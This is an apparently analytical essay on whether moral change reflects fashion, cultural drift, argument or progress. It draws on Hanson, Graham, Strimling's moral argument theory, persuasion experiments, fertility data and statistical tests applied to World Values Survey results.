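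People don't like to admit to following a fashion, so Hanson expects fashions mostly where people can believe the new thing is an improvement. Engineers agree on what a screw is for, and screws don't go in and out of style, but tastes in jackets and songs change constantly, and people disagree about what makes them good. Morals seem more like jackets, since people disagree about how to weigh loyalty against fairness or freedom.

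Hanson thinks fashions are more common in matters of individual choice, so fashion fits morals less well. In September 2026 he wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that morality is collective because people define and enforce it together. One person can change how they dress but can't make divorce respectable alone. They can, however, announce a new opinion, which takes little effort and is easy for others to see.

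The programmer and investor Paul Graham described moral fashions much earlier, in *What You Can't Say* (2004). He thinks the first people to adopt one want to stand out, and that a much larger number then join because they are afraid of standing out. Fashions in clothes often start by accident, but he thinks moral fashions more often start when a group wants to stop others from saying something and is both strong enough to enforce a taboo and nervous enough to need one. For example, Copernicus dedicated his book on the Earth's motion to the pope, but Galileo got into trouble for the same idea decades later, when the Catholic Church felt threatened by the Reformation.

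A change that spreads through status can still be good. According to *an interesting paper on cultural evolution*, a blog post about research on footbinding, the practice declined partly because people came to see it as low-status, but its first opponents could have had good reasons to oppose it.

### When harmful values stop dying out

In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson tells Ivan that fashion worries him partly because he thinks nothing now removes its bad results. When habits can vary within a society, people can try them out and copy whatever works, but some habits have to be the same for everyone. Almost every country bans payment for donated kidneys, for example, so nobody there can find out what would happen without the ban. Hanson thinks such shared rules improve mainly when whole cultures with bad rules shrink or disappear. He compares this to business,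 where company cultures tend to decay even though managers have strong reasons to prevent it, and much of an industry's progress comes from better firms replacing worse ones.

In his view, this process has to keep at least some cultures to ways of life that can last. How well it works depends on four conditions, and he thinks all four have worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700, according to Hanson | Now, according to Hanson |
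|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities of about a thousand people | One or two hundred nations, whose elites largely share one culture |
| Penalty for harmful norms | Famine, disease or war destroyed the community, and neighbours absorbed it | Rich and peaceful societies survive; low birth rates take centuries to have an effect |
| Speed at which circumstances change | The world economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
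| Speed at which norms change | Slow, and mostly unnoticed | Fast, because activists and youth movements want change |

Hanson concludes that values now drift away from what helps societies last, that fashion causes much of this drift, and that little corrects it. In *Our Big Oops* he says that the few people aware of the problem can't yet see an attractive remedy. He thinks high fertility might bring back competition, but also poverty. He also thinks AI systems would add to the selection pressure on cultures only if they were free to develop their own cultures. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt that don't involve mass death and fragmentation.

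The first column of the table may make the past look too orderly. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate that about 2 to 31 per cent of local groups died out in each generation. They calculated that at such rates a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group extinction. If peasant cultures elsewhere died out no faster, many of the values they held in 1700 had never been tested much.

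Cultures can also change for the better without anyone dying. In the economics paper *Cultural Evolution*, the death or growth of groups is only one of three mechanisms. The other two are parents passing on traits that suit their circumstances and people adopting traits from other groups. Hanson accepts that people learn well when results are easy to measure, as when fishers copy whoever catches the most fish, but thinks morals rarely provide such feedback. But they sometimes do. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 after a long moral campaign and repealed the ban in 1933, when voters had seen the smuggling and lost tax revenue that came with it.

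### Can people average fashions away?

Graham is more hopeful, and suggests comparing present taboos with the views of other periods and cultures. If only we forbid an idea that people in many other times and places thought harmless, we may be mistaken. His example is a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that advised staff not to compliment a colleague's clothes.

Hanson takes this to mean that each period's fashions distort a few of its morals, independently of earlier fashions, so averaging over many periods would cancel out the errors. He objects that moral fashions build on one another and can drift ever further from where they started.

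Suppose today's view on some question is typically 0.3 away from the best view. If each of the last nine generations was off by the same typical amount, independently, their average would typically be off by only 0.1. If values instead started at the best view and then took nine random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, today's view would again typically be off by 0.3, but the average of the nine generations would be off by 0.19. After 36 such steps, the average of all 36 generations would be off by 0.35. In a random walk, looking further back helps only if one gives the oldest views the most weight, and Hanson has no independent evidence that the oldest views were right.

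One problem with Graham's method is that it makes the ban on slavery a possible mistake, because most past societies accepted slavery. He asks whether each forbidden idea might be true, so he would presumably still reject slavery, but he would be doing so by argument. The comparison with past societies only suggests which ideas to examine. He also says that the age of consent "fluctuates like hemlines", but Parliament raised England's from 12 to 13 in 1875 and to 16 in 1885, and it hasn't come down since.

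### Direction, reversal and survival

A commenter on *Beware Moral Fashion* asked why Hanson calls moral change a random walk when it seems to head in a particular direction, roughly towards utilitarianism. Hanson had allowed for this by saying that the average step need not be zero. Statisticians can test for a nonzero average step, but something still has to explain it. The pursuit of status doesn't, because people could gain just as much status by adopting a harsher morality early.

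In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that weak selection has let people slide back to the attitudes that come most naturally to them, which would explain the direction of value change. He compares the world's elites, who talk until they agree and then expect governments everywhere to go along, to a forager band settling a dispute by gossip. However, in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he defined drift as the change that remains after setting aside selection and humans' long-evolved responses to circumstances. If wealth makes people more egalitarian by triggering an old disposition, that change isn't drift by his definition.

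Fashions also tend to reverse, because a view no longer sets anyone apart once everybody holds it. Opposing slavery stopped impressing people long ago, yet high-status people still oppose it. Fear could explain this, as Graham's theory suggests, since defending slavery would end most careers. But then people should defend it where they can speak anonymously, and hardly anyone online calls for its return, even though racism is common there.

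Moral vocabulary behaves much more like a fashion than moral values do. When campaigners founded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1909, "colored" was a polite term. Polite Americans have since moved on to "Negro", "black" and "African American". Graham argues in *The Origins of Wokeness* that frequently changing rules let people look virtuous just by keeping up, and get decent people into trouble for falling behind. But support for racial equality kept growing over the same century, even as the approved words changed.

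Even if Hanson is right that modern values are maladaptive, they may still be good. He calls a culture adaptive if it lasts and leaves descendants. Slavery and footbinding lasted for centuries under the strong selection he describes. He told Ivan that one way to raise the birth rate would be to let businesses bring up children and sell them at 18, which the law forbids as slavery. He doesn't favour this and knows most people hate it, but it would be adaptive. The things he most wants to save, such as open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes, spread mainly in the centuries when he thinks selection was weakening.

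*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working normally, and the result would be a disaster only for people with liberal values. Hanson replied that this is what he means, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christians from replacing it. His argument is therefore a warning to people with modern values that those values may not survive, but it gives them no reason to think the values are wrong.

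### Falling fertility

Birth rates led Hanson to the subject and remain his main example. According to *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), world fertility fell below the level needed to keep the population constant for the first time in 2025, and the population will peak around 2055. Hanson found about half a dozen cultural trends behind the fall, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention. He was puzzled that they all changed fertility in the same direction.

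The fact that all six trends lower fertility counts against random drift. If they were independent and each as likely to raise fertility as to lower it, all six would lower it only once in 64 times, so a common cause is more likely. Weak selection might explain why nothing has corrected the trends, but not why they all lower fertility. The timing is also a problem. Hanson's example of a nation absorbing its peasant cultures is France in the late nineteenth century, but French birth rates had begun to fall about a hundred years earlier.

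Economists disagree about how much changing values have contributed to falling birth rates. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries*, think parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure have changed. That supports Hanson's claim that the cause is cultural, but it doesn't show that the change is arbitrary. A woman who has two children instead of five because she can now become a doctor may have an excellent reason. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, emphasizes modern conditions more, because they make it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. On his explanation, people could want the same things as their great-grandparents and still have smaller families.

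Falling fertility shows that behaviour which shrinks a population can spread through most of the world without anything quickly stopping it. It is weak evidence about other modern values, because a society could oppose slavery and torture and still have many children.

Hanson expects high-fertility groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) to take over in a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would number about 410 million in two centuries and pass 8 billion in just under three. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says grew as fast for three hundred years. But the sociologist Rodney Stark, who estimated a similar growth rate, thought much of that growth came from Christians converting their friends and relatives.

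The Amish convert hardly anyone, so their growth depends on keeping their children. Ivan objected that secular society has long drawn people out of such groups and could continue to. Hanson answered that once people leave, they soon have small families too, and that a shrinking secular society will eventually have less to attract people with. Until then, the projection depends heavily on how many leave. If every Amish couple had six children and only two of them stayed, the group wouldn't grow.

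## Whether arguments change a society's morals

High birth rates can spread a group's values only over generations, but American opinion on same-sex marriage reversed in about 25 years. Hanson thinks reason has little to do with changes this fast. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and their colleagues think argument explains many of them. Their moral argument theory predicts which views will spread and how quickly, based on the kinds of argument people can offer for each side.

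### How one side gains

The theory builds on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, who sort moral arguments by the concerns they appeal to. Surveys suggest nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, while authority, loyalty and purity matter a great deal to some people and little to others. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) calls people who respond to all six concerns "moral conservatives" and people who respond only to harm, fairness and liberty "moral liberals", while acknowledging that this is a simplification.

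Supporters of gay marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority. Support for gay marriage therefore has the argument advantage. Liberals who oppose it may change their minds after talking to a supporter, but those who support it will seldom hear an opposing argument that persuades them. Conservatives can be persuaded either way, depending on which side they hear from more. As more liberals come to support gay marriage, conservatives hear more arguments for it and begin to support it too.

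In the mathematical version, *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *q* is the share of liberals in the population. In each period, a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If it differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability *s* in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability *s*, but away from it only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The shares then change by:

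Change in *l* = *ds*[*a*(1 − *l*)(*ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)(*l* − *c*)]

Change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose half the population is liberal, the advantage is 0.5, half of each group holds the opinion, and *d* times *s* is 0.1. Support for the opinion among liberals rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0125, to 51.25 per cent. Support among conservatives stays at 50 per cent because they have heard equally from both sides. In the next period, support among conservatives rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0125, to 50.06 per cent, and support among liberals reaches about 52.45 per cent.

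An unpopular view spreads much more slowly at first. If only 1 per cent of each group held it, liberals would gain 0.05 percentage points in the first period, because hardly anyone would be arguing for it. But the view would keep growing, so the theory alone doesn't explain why opposition to slavery took thousands of years to spread. Strimling told Nautilus that the process only works if people discuss the issue. For most of history, few people could read, and fewer could safely argue with their rulers.

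### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues used international surveys that have asked people about moral issues since the 1980s. They also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various arguments could support each side of an issue. An opinion's argument advantage is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it, minus the average rating of those against it. Americans and Greeks gave almost the same ratings, as did men and women.

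Opinions with a bigger argument advantage tended to gain more support. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, the correlation between advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in another. It was 0.63 for all 33 issues, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in how opinions changed. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest, with the ratio of people who accepted it to people who didn't nearly doubling every decade. Change was also faster in societies with more moral liberals.

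The theory's clearest failure was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had one of the largest advantages, but support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration gave people practical worries that the theory leaves out. Buchanan and Powell would expect the same result if people saw immigrants as a threat. Acceptance of adultery also fell, although it had a slight advantage. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose somewhat, although the opposing position had a clear advantage.

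Opinion moved in the predicted direction on only 19 of the 33 issues, according to the estimates that use all the data. Most of the failed predictions were on issues where neither side had much of an advantage. But 13 of the 19 correct predictions were about sex, marriage, abortion or the roles of men and women, and the surveys covered homosexuality and sex before marriage twice each. One broad change in sexual and family morality could therefore account for much of the result.

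The researchers also calculated which side had the advantage in arguments from authority, loyalty and purity. That side tended to lose support, with a correlation of −0.65. We would expect this if people were responding to arguments about harm and fairness, but also if wealth and security had weakened people's respect for authority and tradition without anyone hearing a new argument. Both could be true, since people who grow up in security seem to care relatively more about harm and fairness. Security would then help determine how many moral liberals there are, and arguments would account for the rest of the change in opinion.

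### Forecasting American opinion

The group had already found a similar pattern in the United States. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that, in a 2019 study, argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed on 74 issues over 44 years. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 for 35 policies.

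In studies like these, however, people rated the arguments after opinion had changed. Anyone who has heard the case for gay marriage for years may find it easier to think of arguments for it, so a view's success could partly explain its apparent advantage. People on both sides of an issue give similar ratings, which is evidence against this explanation, but a forecast made before opinion changes is a better test.

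In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast how 102 opinions in the General Social Survey, a regular survey of Americans, would change through 2030. When they tested their method by using opinions up to 2010 to predict those of 2018, its forecasts were typically off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change.

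The next survey, in 2021, covered 60 of the opinions. This time the forecasts were typically off by 5.4 points, the same as extending past trends and slightly better than assuming no change, which was off by 5.7. They got the direction right for 68 per cent of the opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends. So argument advantage helped only a little in predicting how opinions would change.

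The pandemic made this a difficult test. The survey moved from interviews at home to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol may also have suddenly changed opinions on race, policing and free speech. Without 14 questions related to those events, the forecasts got the direction right 76 per cent of the time and did better than past trends. But the researchers decided to exclude these questions only after seeing the results. Three years is also a short time to test a theory about slow trends, so the later forecasts should be a better test.

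### What a few sentences can do

Jansson and Strimling tested whether individual people respond to arguments as the theory assumes. They asked Americans how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Before answering the second time, some read a short argument for each statement based on harm or fairness, some read one based on authority, loyalty or purity, and the rest read nothing. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 375 remained.

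| What people read | Average change among conservatives | Average change among liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Authority, loyalty or purity arguments | +4.5 | −5.5 |
| Harm or fairness arguments | +5.7 | +5.6 |

Harm and fairness arguments thus moved both groups by about nine points compared with reading nothing, while the other arguments moved only conservatives. This fits the theory, though nine points is less than a twentieth of the scale. Making two kinds of argument equally good is also hard. For example, the purity argument for universal healthcare was that it would purify America of infectious diseases, which may have sounded odd even to people who care about purity. The researchers measured opinions immediately, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

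### Haidt and reasoning after the fact

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and then look for reasons, like a lawyer defending a client. He described interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people said this was wrong, and kept saying so after they ran out of reasons. Later experiments suggest that some of them did have a reason, since they thought the pair had taken a serious risk even if nothing bad came of it.

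Other evidence that irrelevant feelings drive moral judgement is weaker than it once seemed. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment in which people judged more harshly after researchers sprayed a foul smell in the room. But in 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed many experiments on disgust and found only a small average effect, which may disappear once unpublished results are taken into account.

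There is better evidence that people resist opposing reasons. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people reasons for and against their decisions in moral dilemmas. Few people changed their decisions, and participants rated the reasons that supported their own decisions more favourably. Rehren (2020) found that when people's moral judgements did change over time, reasons didn't easily explain the changes.

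Haidt's view still leaves some room for argument, because he thinks other people can change our minds by giving us new intuitions. Strimling and colleagues reply that their theory only needs people to change their minds occasionally, and that it isn't clear how intuitions would move a whole society in any one direction. This is a good objection to explaining a trend by fixed intuitions. But intuitions can also change, for example when someone who disapproved of homosexuality learns that a friend is gay, and such changes could move a society in one direction without any argument.

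### Does moral reasoning cause moral progress?

Rehren and Blunden think nobody knows whether arguments change a society's morals. They examine theories that large numbers of people improved their moral beliefs by reasoning, especially Kumar and Campbell's theory of consistency reasoning. Kumar and Campbell cite experiments in which people's judgement of one dilemma depended on which other dilemma they had read first. Rehren and Blunden object that this result has other explanations, and that in one of the experiments the effect was only half a point on a seven-point scale. Many small changes could add up to a large one, but only if people reasoned about morality fairly often and the changes lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that shows either.

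They find the historical evidence no better. If people became better informed about a minority in the same decades that attitudes to it improved, that doesn't show that the same individuals learned more and changed their attitudes, or that the learning came first. Rising incomes or pressure to conform could have caused both. Even if information changed attitudes, it may have done so through sympathy. Psychologists find that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, and to a lesser extent by teaching them facts.

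Moral argument theory, which Rehren and Blunden don't discuss, meets some of these objections. The forecasts came before the 2021 survey, so the changes they predicted can't have influenced how people rated the arguments. There is also some evidence about individuals. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (2022), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that the more often American liberals discussed politics, the more liberal their views were, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Discussion made little difference among conservatives. But people with strong liberal views may simply enjoy talking about politics more. Research on the theory also hasn't ruled out wealth and security as common causes, or shown that the effects of arguments last.

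Hanson regards argument as a weak force compared with wealth, status and conformity. *Contra Huemer On Morals* gives clothing as an example of a trend that argument did not cause. Ornate clothes showed that their wearer was rich until industry made them cheap enough for the middle classes. The rich then turned to plainer clothes, and fashions changed in the same direction in many countries.

Hanson is probably right that a single argument seldom has much effect. But even a small, steady pressure from arguments could have produced the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Argument advantage also partly explains why opinion changed so much faster on some issues than on others, which wealth and status don't obviously explain.

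### Can a philosopher get people to give money?

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so several researchers have tested whether arguments can persuade people to donate money. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues at first failed repeatedly to write an argument that did. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments. In three of them, participants had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. People who had read a story about a child helped by donations promised about $1 more on average than people who had read something unrelated, such as a passage from a physics textbook. Some of the philosophical arguments worked as well as the stories, but others didn't work.

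Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for the best argument, and most entries came from professional philosophers, psychologists and economists. The winners, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, pointed out that $25 could save a child in a poor country from going blind, and asked readers what they would give to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes a later experiment with 2,161 people, in which five promising arguments from the contest raised donations by about $1.

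In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested Singer's best-known argument, that anyone who would rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond should also help children far away. They added to it the point that evolution may explain why we care more about nearby victims. The combined argument raised donations about as much as a well-tested emotional appeal with a picture of a child.

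These experiments show that an argument can affect what people do as well as what they say, but they don't show that people followed the logic. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May found that their texts seemed to work by engaging readers' emotions and imagination, which a philosophical argument about a child going blind can also do. When researchers tested all 90 contest entries on about 9,000 people, entries that mentioned children did better than average. Entries that answered objections did slightly worse, although answering objections usually strengthens an argument.

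### Persuasive arguments and good ones

A bad argument can change someone's mind. The equations of moral argument theory don't account for whether an argument is sound, so according to the theory a false claim about harm would spread an opinion as fast as a true one. The people who rated the arguments judged whether each one could support an opinion, not whether it was correct. The nine statements in Jansson and Strimling's experiment included calls to ban pornography and to maintain military spending, and no participant read arguments against them.

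Which arguments people can use depends partly on the facts. Strimling told Nautilus that one can stretch the arguments for a position a little, but not much. If slaves had been as happy as slaveholders claimed, defenders of slavery would have had much better arguments about harm, but escaped slaves could tell people otherwise. Where people can check such claims, moral change driven by appeals to harm and liberty will respond to reasons to some extent.

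However, checking the facts doesn't settle whose harm counts. Acceptance of abortion had an argument advantage of 0.20, but someone who thinks a foetus has the same moral status as a child would say that the harm to it outweighs the other considerations, however many there are. An advantage among the arguments people recognise can't show that they have considered everyone whose harm should count.

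Appeals to authority and tradition can also be good arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) calls reason an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas guns work equally well for anyone. But the essay also raises the possibility that reason sometimes works better for people who are wrong. It was responding to *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes how some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter cassava. A cook who skipped most of these steps would get rid of the bitter taste and notice no ill effects, but the cyanide left in the food could slowly poison her family. Her best argument for keeping the steps would have been "Our ancestors did it this way", which moral liberals would have found unconvincing.

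Arguments change minds more easily when people can recognise a right answer once someone explains it. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students solved a difficult logic puzzle alone, but 75 per cent of groups solved it after discussion. People can rarely check the answer to a moral question so easily, though they can check some of the facts that bear on it.

Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people respond to the strength of a reason for giving when it depends on facts about a charity's effectiveness. Some participants read figures showing that a charity's programme was highly effective, and others read figures showing that it did almost no good. Both groups gave about the same amount. However, the participants had nobody to argue with, whereas in a public debate lasting years, somebody might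 have pointed out that the second programme barely worked.

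## Statistical tests of direction against random change

Good arguments, growing wealth and cultural selection would each push values in a particular direction, but random drift would not. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel outlines a test for such a push. Researchers would find out what many cultures valued over several centuries, or ideally millennia, score each value between -1 and +1, and check whether the scores showed a trend. He admits that this would be hard to do well, and nobody has done it on that scale. But surveys now cover four decades, and computers can search two centuries of books.

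### Attraction and chance

Suppose the morally best score for racial equality is +0.8. If societies make moral progress, they should tend to move toward +0.8, with some setbacks, and stay near it once they get there. Schwitzgebel imagines a society whose score goes from -0.6 to -0.4, -0.1, -0.2 and then +0.2. He calls values like +0.8 "magnetic". If values follow a random walk, societies don't tend to stay near any particular value, and a trend in one society has an even chance of going the other way in another.

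The two theories also predict different changes in the gaps between societies. If every society closes a tenth of its remaining distance to +0.8 in each generation, one that starts at -0.6 will reach about +0.31 after ten generations, and the gap between any two societies will shrink by about two-thirds. If societies start at the same value and drift independently, they will tend to move apart.

Some movement will happen by chance. After n independent steps with a standard deviation of s, a value with no preferred direction has typically moved:

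s × √n

Ten steps of 0.1 therefore give a typical move of about 0.32, because many of the steps cancel out. A move of 1.0 would be more than three standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 600 tries. If researchers picked a value in advance and found it had moved that far, they could reject the simple random walk with some confidence.

A weak push is much harder to detect. Suppose a value rises by an average of 0.02 a generation on top of its random steps. After n generations, the push has raised the value by 0.02 × n, while the random steps have typically moved it by 0.1 × √n. The push is twice as large as the typical random movement only after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. With 25 independent societies subject to the same push, four generations would be enough, since most of their random movements would cancel out in the average.

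### How chance can look like direction

A researcher who examines all 26 of Schwitzgebel's values and reports the one that moved most will often find an impressive trend, even if the values changed at random. If each value has about a 4.6 per cent chance of moving more than two standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 26 independent values does so is 1 − 0.9545²⁶, or about 70 per cent. Lists of moral progress are prone to this mistake because people usually draw them up already knowing which values changed. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the issues and predicting the directions before they look at the data.

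Copying between societies makes their random changes correlated, so averaging across societies removes less chance variation. If 25 societies read the same books and watch the same films, for example, their random steps might have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Averaging them would then remove only as much chance variation as averaging 25/(1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent societies. To detect the weak push, researchers would need about 52 generations of data, instead of the four they would need if the 25 societies were independent.

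A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that random change can also have momentum, so a value that has been rising tends to keep rising. If each step has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the typical move over ten steps is about 0.85, compared with 0.32 for uncorrelated steps, and a move of 1.0 is not unusual. Schwitzgebel agreed that trends within a culture might last for decades or centuries by inertia alone. He therefore thinks it may be better to compare cultures, since momentum should carry different cultures in different directions. But that comparison works only if the cultures haven't been copying each other.

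### Hanson's ideal learner

One of Hanson's objections to Huemer, in *Testing Moral Progress*, was that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend, because learners would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. An ideal learner's expectations should follow a random walk, in the sense that the average change they expect in their own confidence is always zero. (The steps needn't be the same size or fully independent, and a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. Mathematicians call this kind of path a martingale.)

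But the average change is zero only by the learner's own estimate, so ideal learners' beliefs can still show a trend. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proved that, on average, evidence never lowers an ideal learner's confidence in the truth. In the earlier example of a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, average confidence in the truth rose from 50 to 68 per cent. A second and third independent witness would raise it to about 76 and 83 per cent.

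Still, ideal learners would be nearly convinced after hearing a few good witnesses, while opinion about slavery and women's rights took generations to change. Hanson adds that moral beliefs should change at the rate relevant information arrives. Printing and mass literacy may help explain why so much of the change is recent, but not why each change continued for so long after it began.

One explanation is that people learn slowly. If new evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence in a claim, but people start at 10 per cent and close only a tenth of the remaining gap each decade, they will reach about 43 per cent after fifty years and 62 per cent after a century. Their confidence rises steadily for a hundred years in response to evidence they had at the start, so they are learning, though more slowly than ideal learners would.

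A view can also take a long time to spread even if each person adopts it overnight. If the ratio of supporters to everyone else doubles every decade, a view that starts with 1 per cent of the population will have about 14 per cent after forty years, 56 per cent after seventy and 91 per cent after a century. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) compared predictions of this kind with American opinion on 55 moral issues and found that they generally held. On many issues, both liberals and conservatives moved in a liberal direction along an S-shaped curve, with conservatives moving later.

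Hanson could answer that rational people would notice such a trend and immediately adopt the views it was heading towards. Few people seem to do this. Forecasters who extended past trends in American moral opinion did slightly better than those who assumed no change, which shouldn't happen if the public were an ideal learner. But slow learners would also produce a steady trend if their evidence was misleading, and a false rumour can spread along the same S-shaped curve as a discovery. Hanson's argument shows that people are not ideal learners, but Huemer never needed them to be, and the argument doesn't show whether they have been learning.

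### Forty years of surveys

The first seven waves of the World Values Survey, from 1981 to 2022, all included the same 40 questions about values. In the 76 countries that took part more than once, 406,185 people answered. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, though they should have become more alike if all the countries were approaching the same values at the same rate. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the variation between countries more than doubled.

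In his reply to Huemer, Hanson said that we have seen values change rather than converge, and that it isn't obvious that opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years ago.

The answers about homosexuality show where the gap opened. Interviewers asked people to rate it from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), and the table gives the share who answered 1 to 4. The Western figures come from Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States*, and the others from its *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries*. The dates are approximate because the "2022" results include surveys from 2017 onwards, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025).

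| Country | Starting year | Share at the start | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1984 | 75% | 28% |
| Spain | 1984 | 70% | 19% |
| Great Britain | 1984 | 61% | 15% |
| Sweden | 1984 | 48% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 1984 | 34% | 6% |
| Pakistan | 2004 | 100% | 91% |
| Indonesia | 2004 | 98% | 93% |
| China | 2004 | 87% | 83% |
| Russia | 2004 | 71% | 75% |
| India | 2004 | 52% | 65% |

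The five Western countries changed much as Schwitzgebel's theory of progress predicts. Disapproval fell in all of them, and the gap between the United States and the Netherlands shrank from 41 points to 22. But part of that narrowing was unavoidable, since Dutch disapproval could fall by at most 34 points. Disapproval in Pakistan started at 100 per cent and could only fall, so the small drop there is poor evidence of attraction. In Russia and India, where disapproval could have moved either way, it rose.

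Countries can move in the same direction at different speeds, so growing differences between them don't mean that values change at random. Between 2000 and the early 2020s, income per person roughly doubled from about $25,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. If a view spreads in an S-shaped curve, places that start late will fall further behind before they catch up. That might be happening here, and differences between countries have grown more slowly in the more recent survey waves.

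Opposite movements are harder to explain in that way. In the first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality for children to learn. In the latest, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia but risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries have also grown more alike over the same period. The surveys therefore fit several regional trends better than either a single worldwide trend or 76 separate random walks.

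### Crying, flirting and headphones

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers more ordinary behaviour than most surveys, which ask about issues that people already argue over, such as abortion and divorce. In 90 societies, 25,422 people rated how appropriate it is to do 15 things, such as singing, arguing or eating, in each of ten settings, including a library, a bus and a funeral, which gave 150 norms. For 12 of the behaviours, the researchers could compare their main results with ratings from about twenty years earlier in 22 of the same societies.

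Norms had changed very little overall. The average rating rose by only 0.03 on a six-point scale, after adjusting for participants' age and sex. But ratings of some behaviours moved in the same direction in almost every society. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in 21. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most societies.

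If the societies had changed independently and at random, the chance of all 22 shifting in the same direction on crying would be about one in two million. They weren't independent, so something they shared must explain much of the agreement. The spread of smartphones could explain the shift on headphones. The survey method also changed in every country, from having each person rate every combination of behaviour and place to having each person rate a random selection. This change could shift the ratings everywhere at once, though it wouldn't obviously make crying more acceptable and flirting less so.

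Before collecting their data, the researchers predicted that people would grow more tolerant of vulgar behaviour and less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour. They were right about inconsiderate behaviour, but people had become stricter about vulgarity too. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of harming others. That might be true, but they thought of it after seeing the result. With only two surveys, they also can't tell whether norms changed gradually or went up and down in between.

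### Two centuries of books

Surveys of values don't go back far enough for Schwitzgebel's test, so some researchers use old books instead. Jetter examined about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (2024). He counted "universal" words, about care, harm and fairness, and "communal" words, about loyalty and authority. He expected universal words to become more common relative to communal ones if moral concern had widened as Singer claims.

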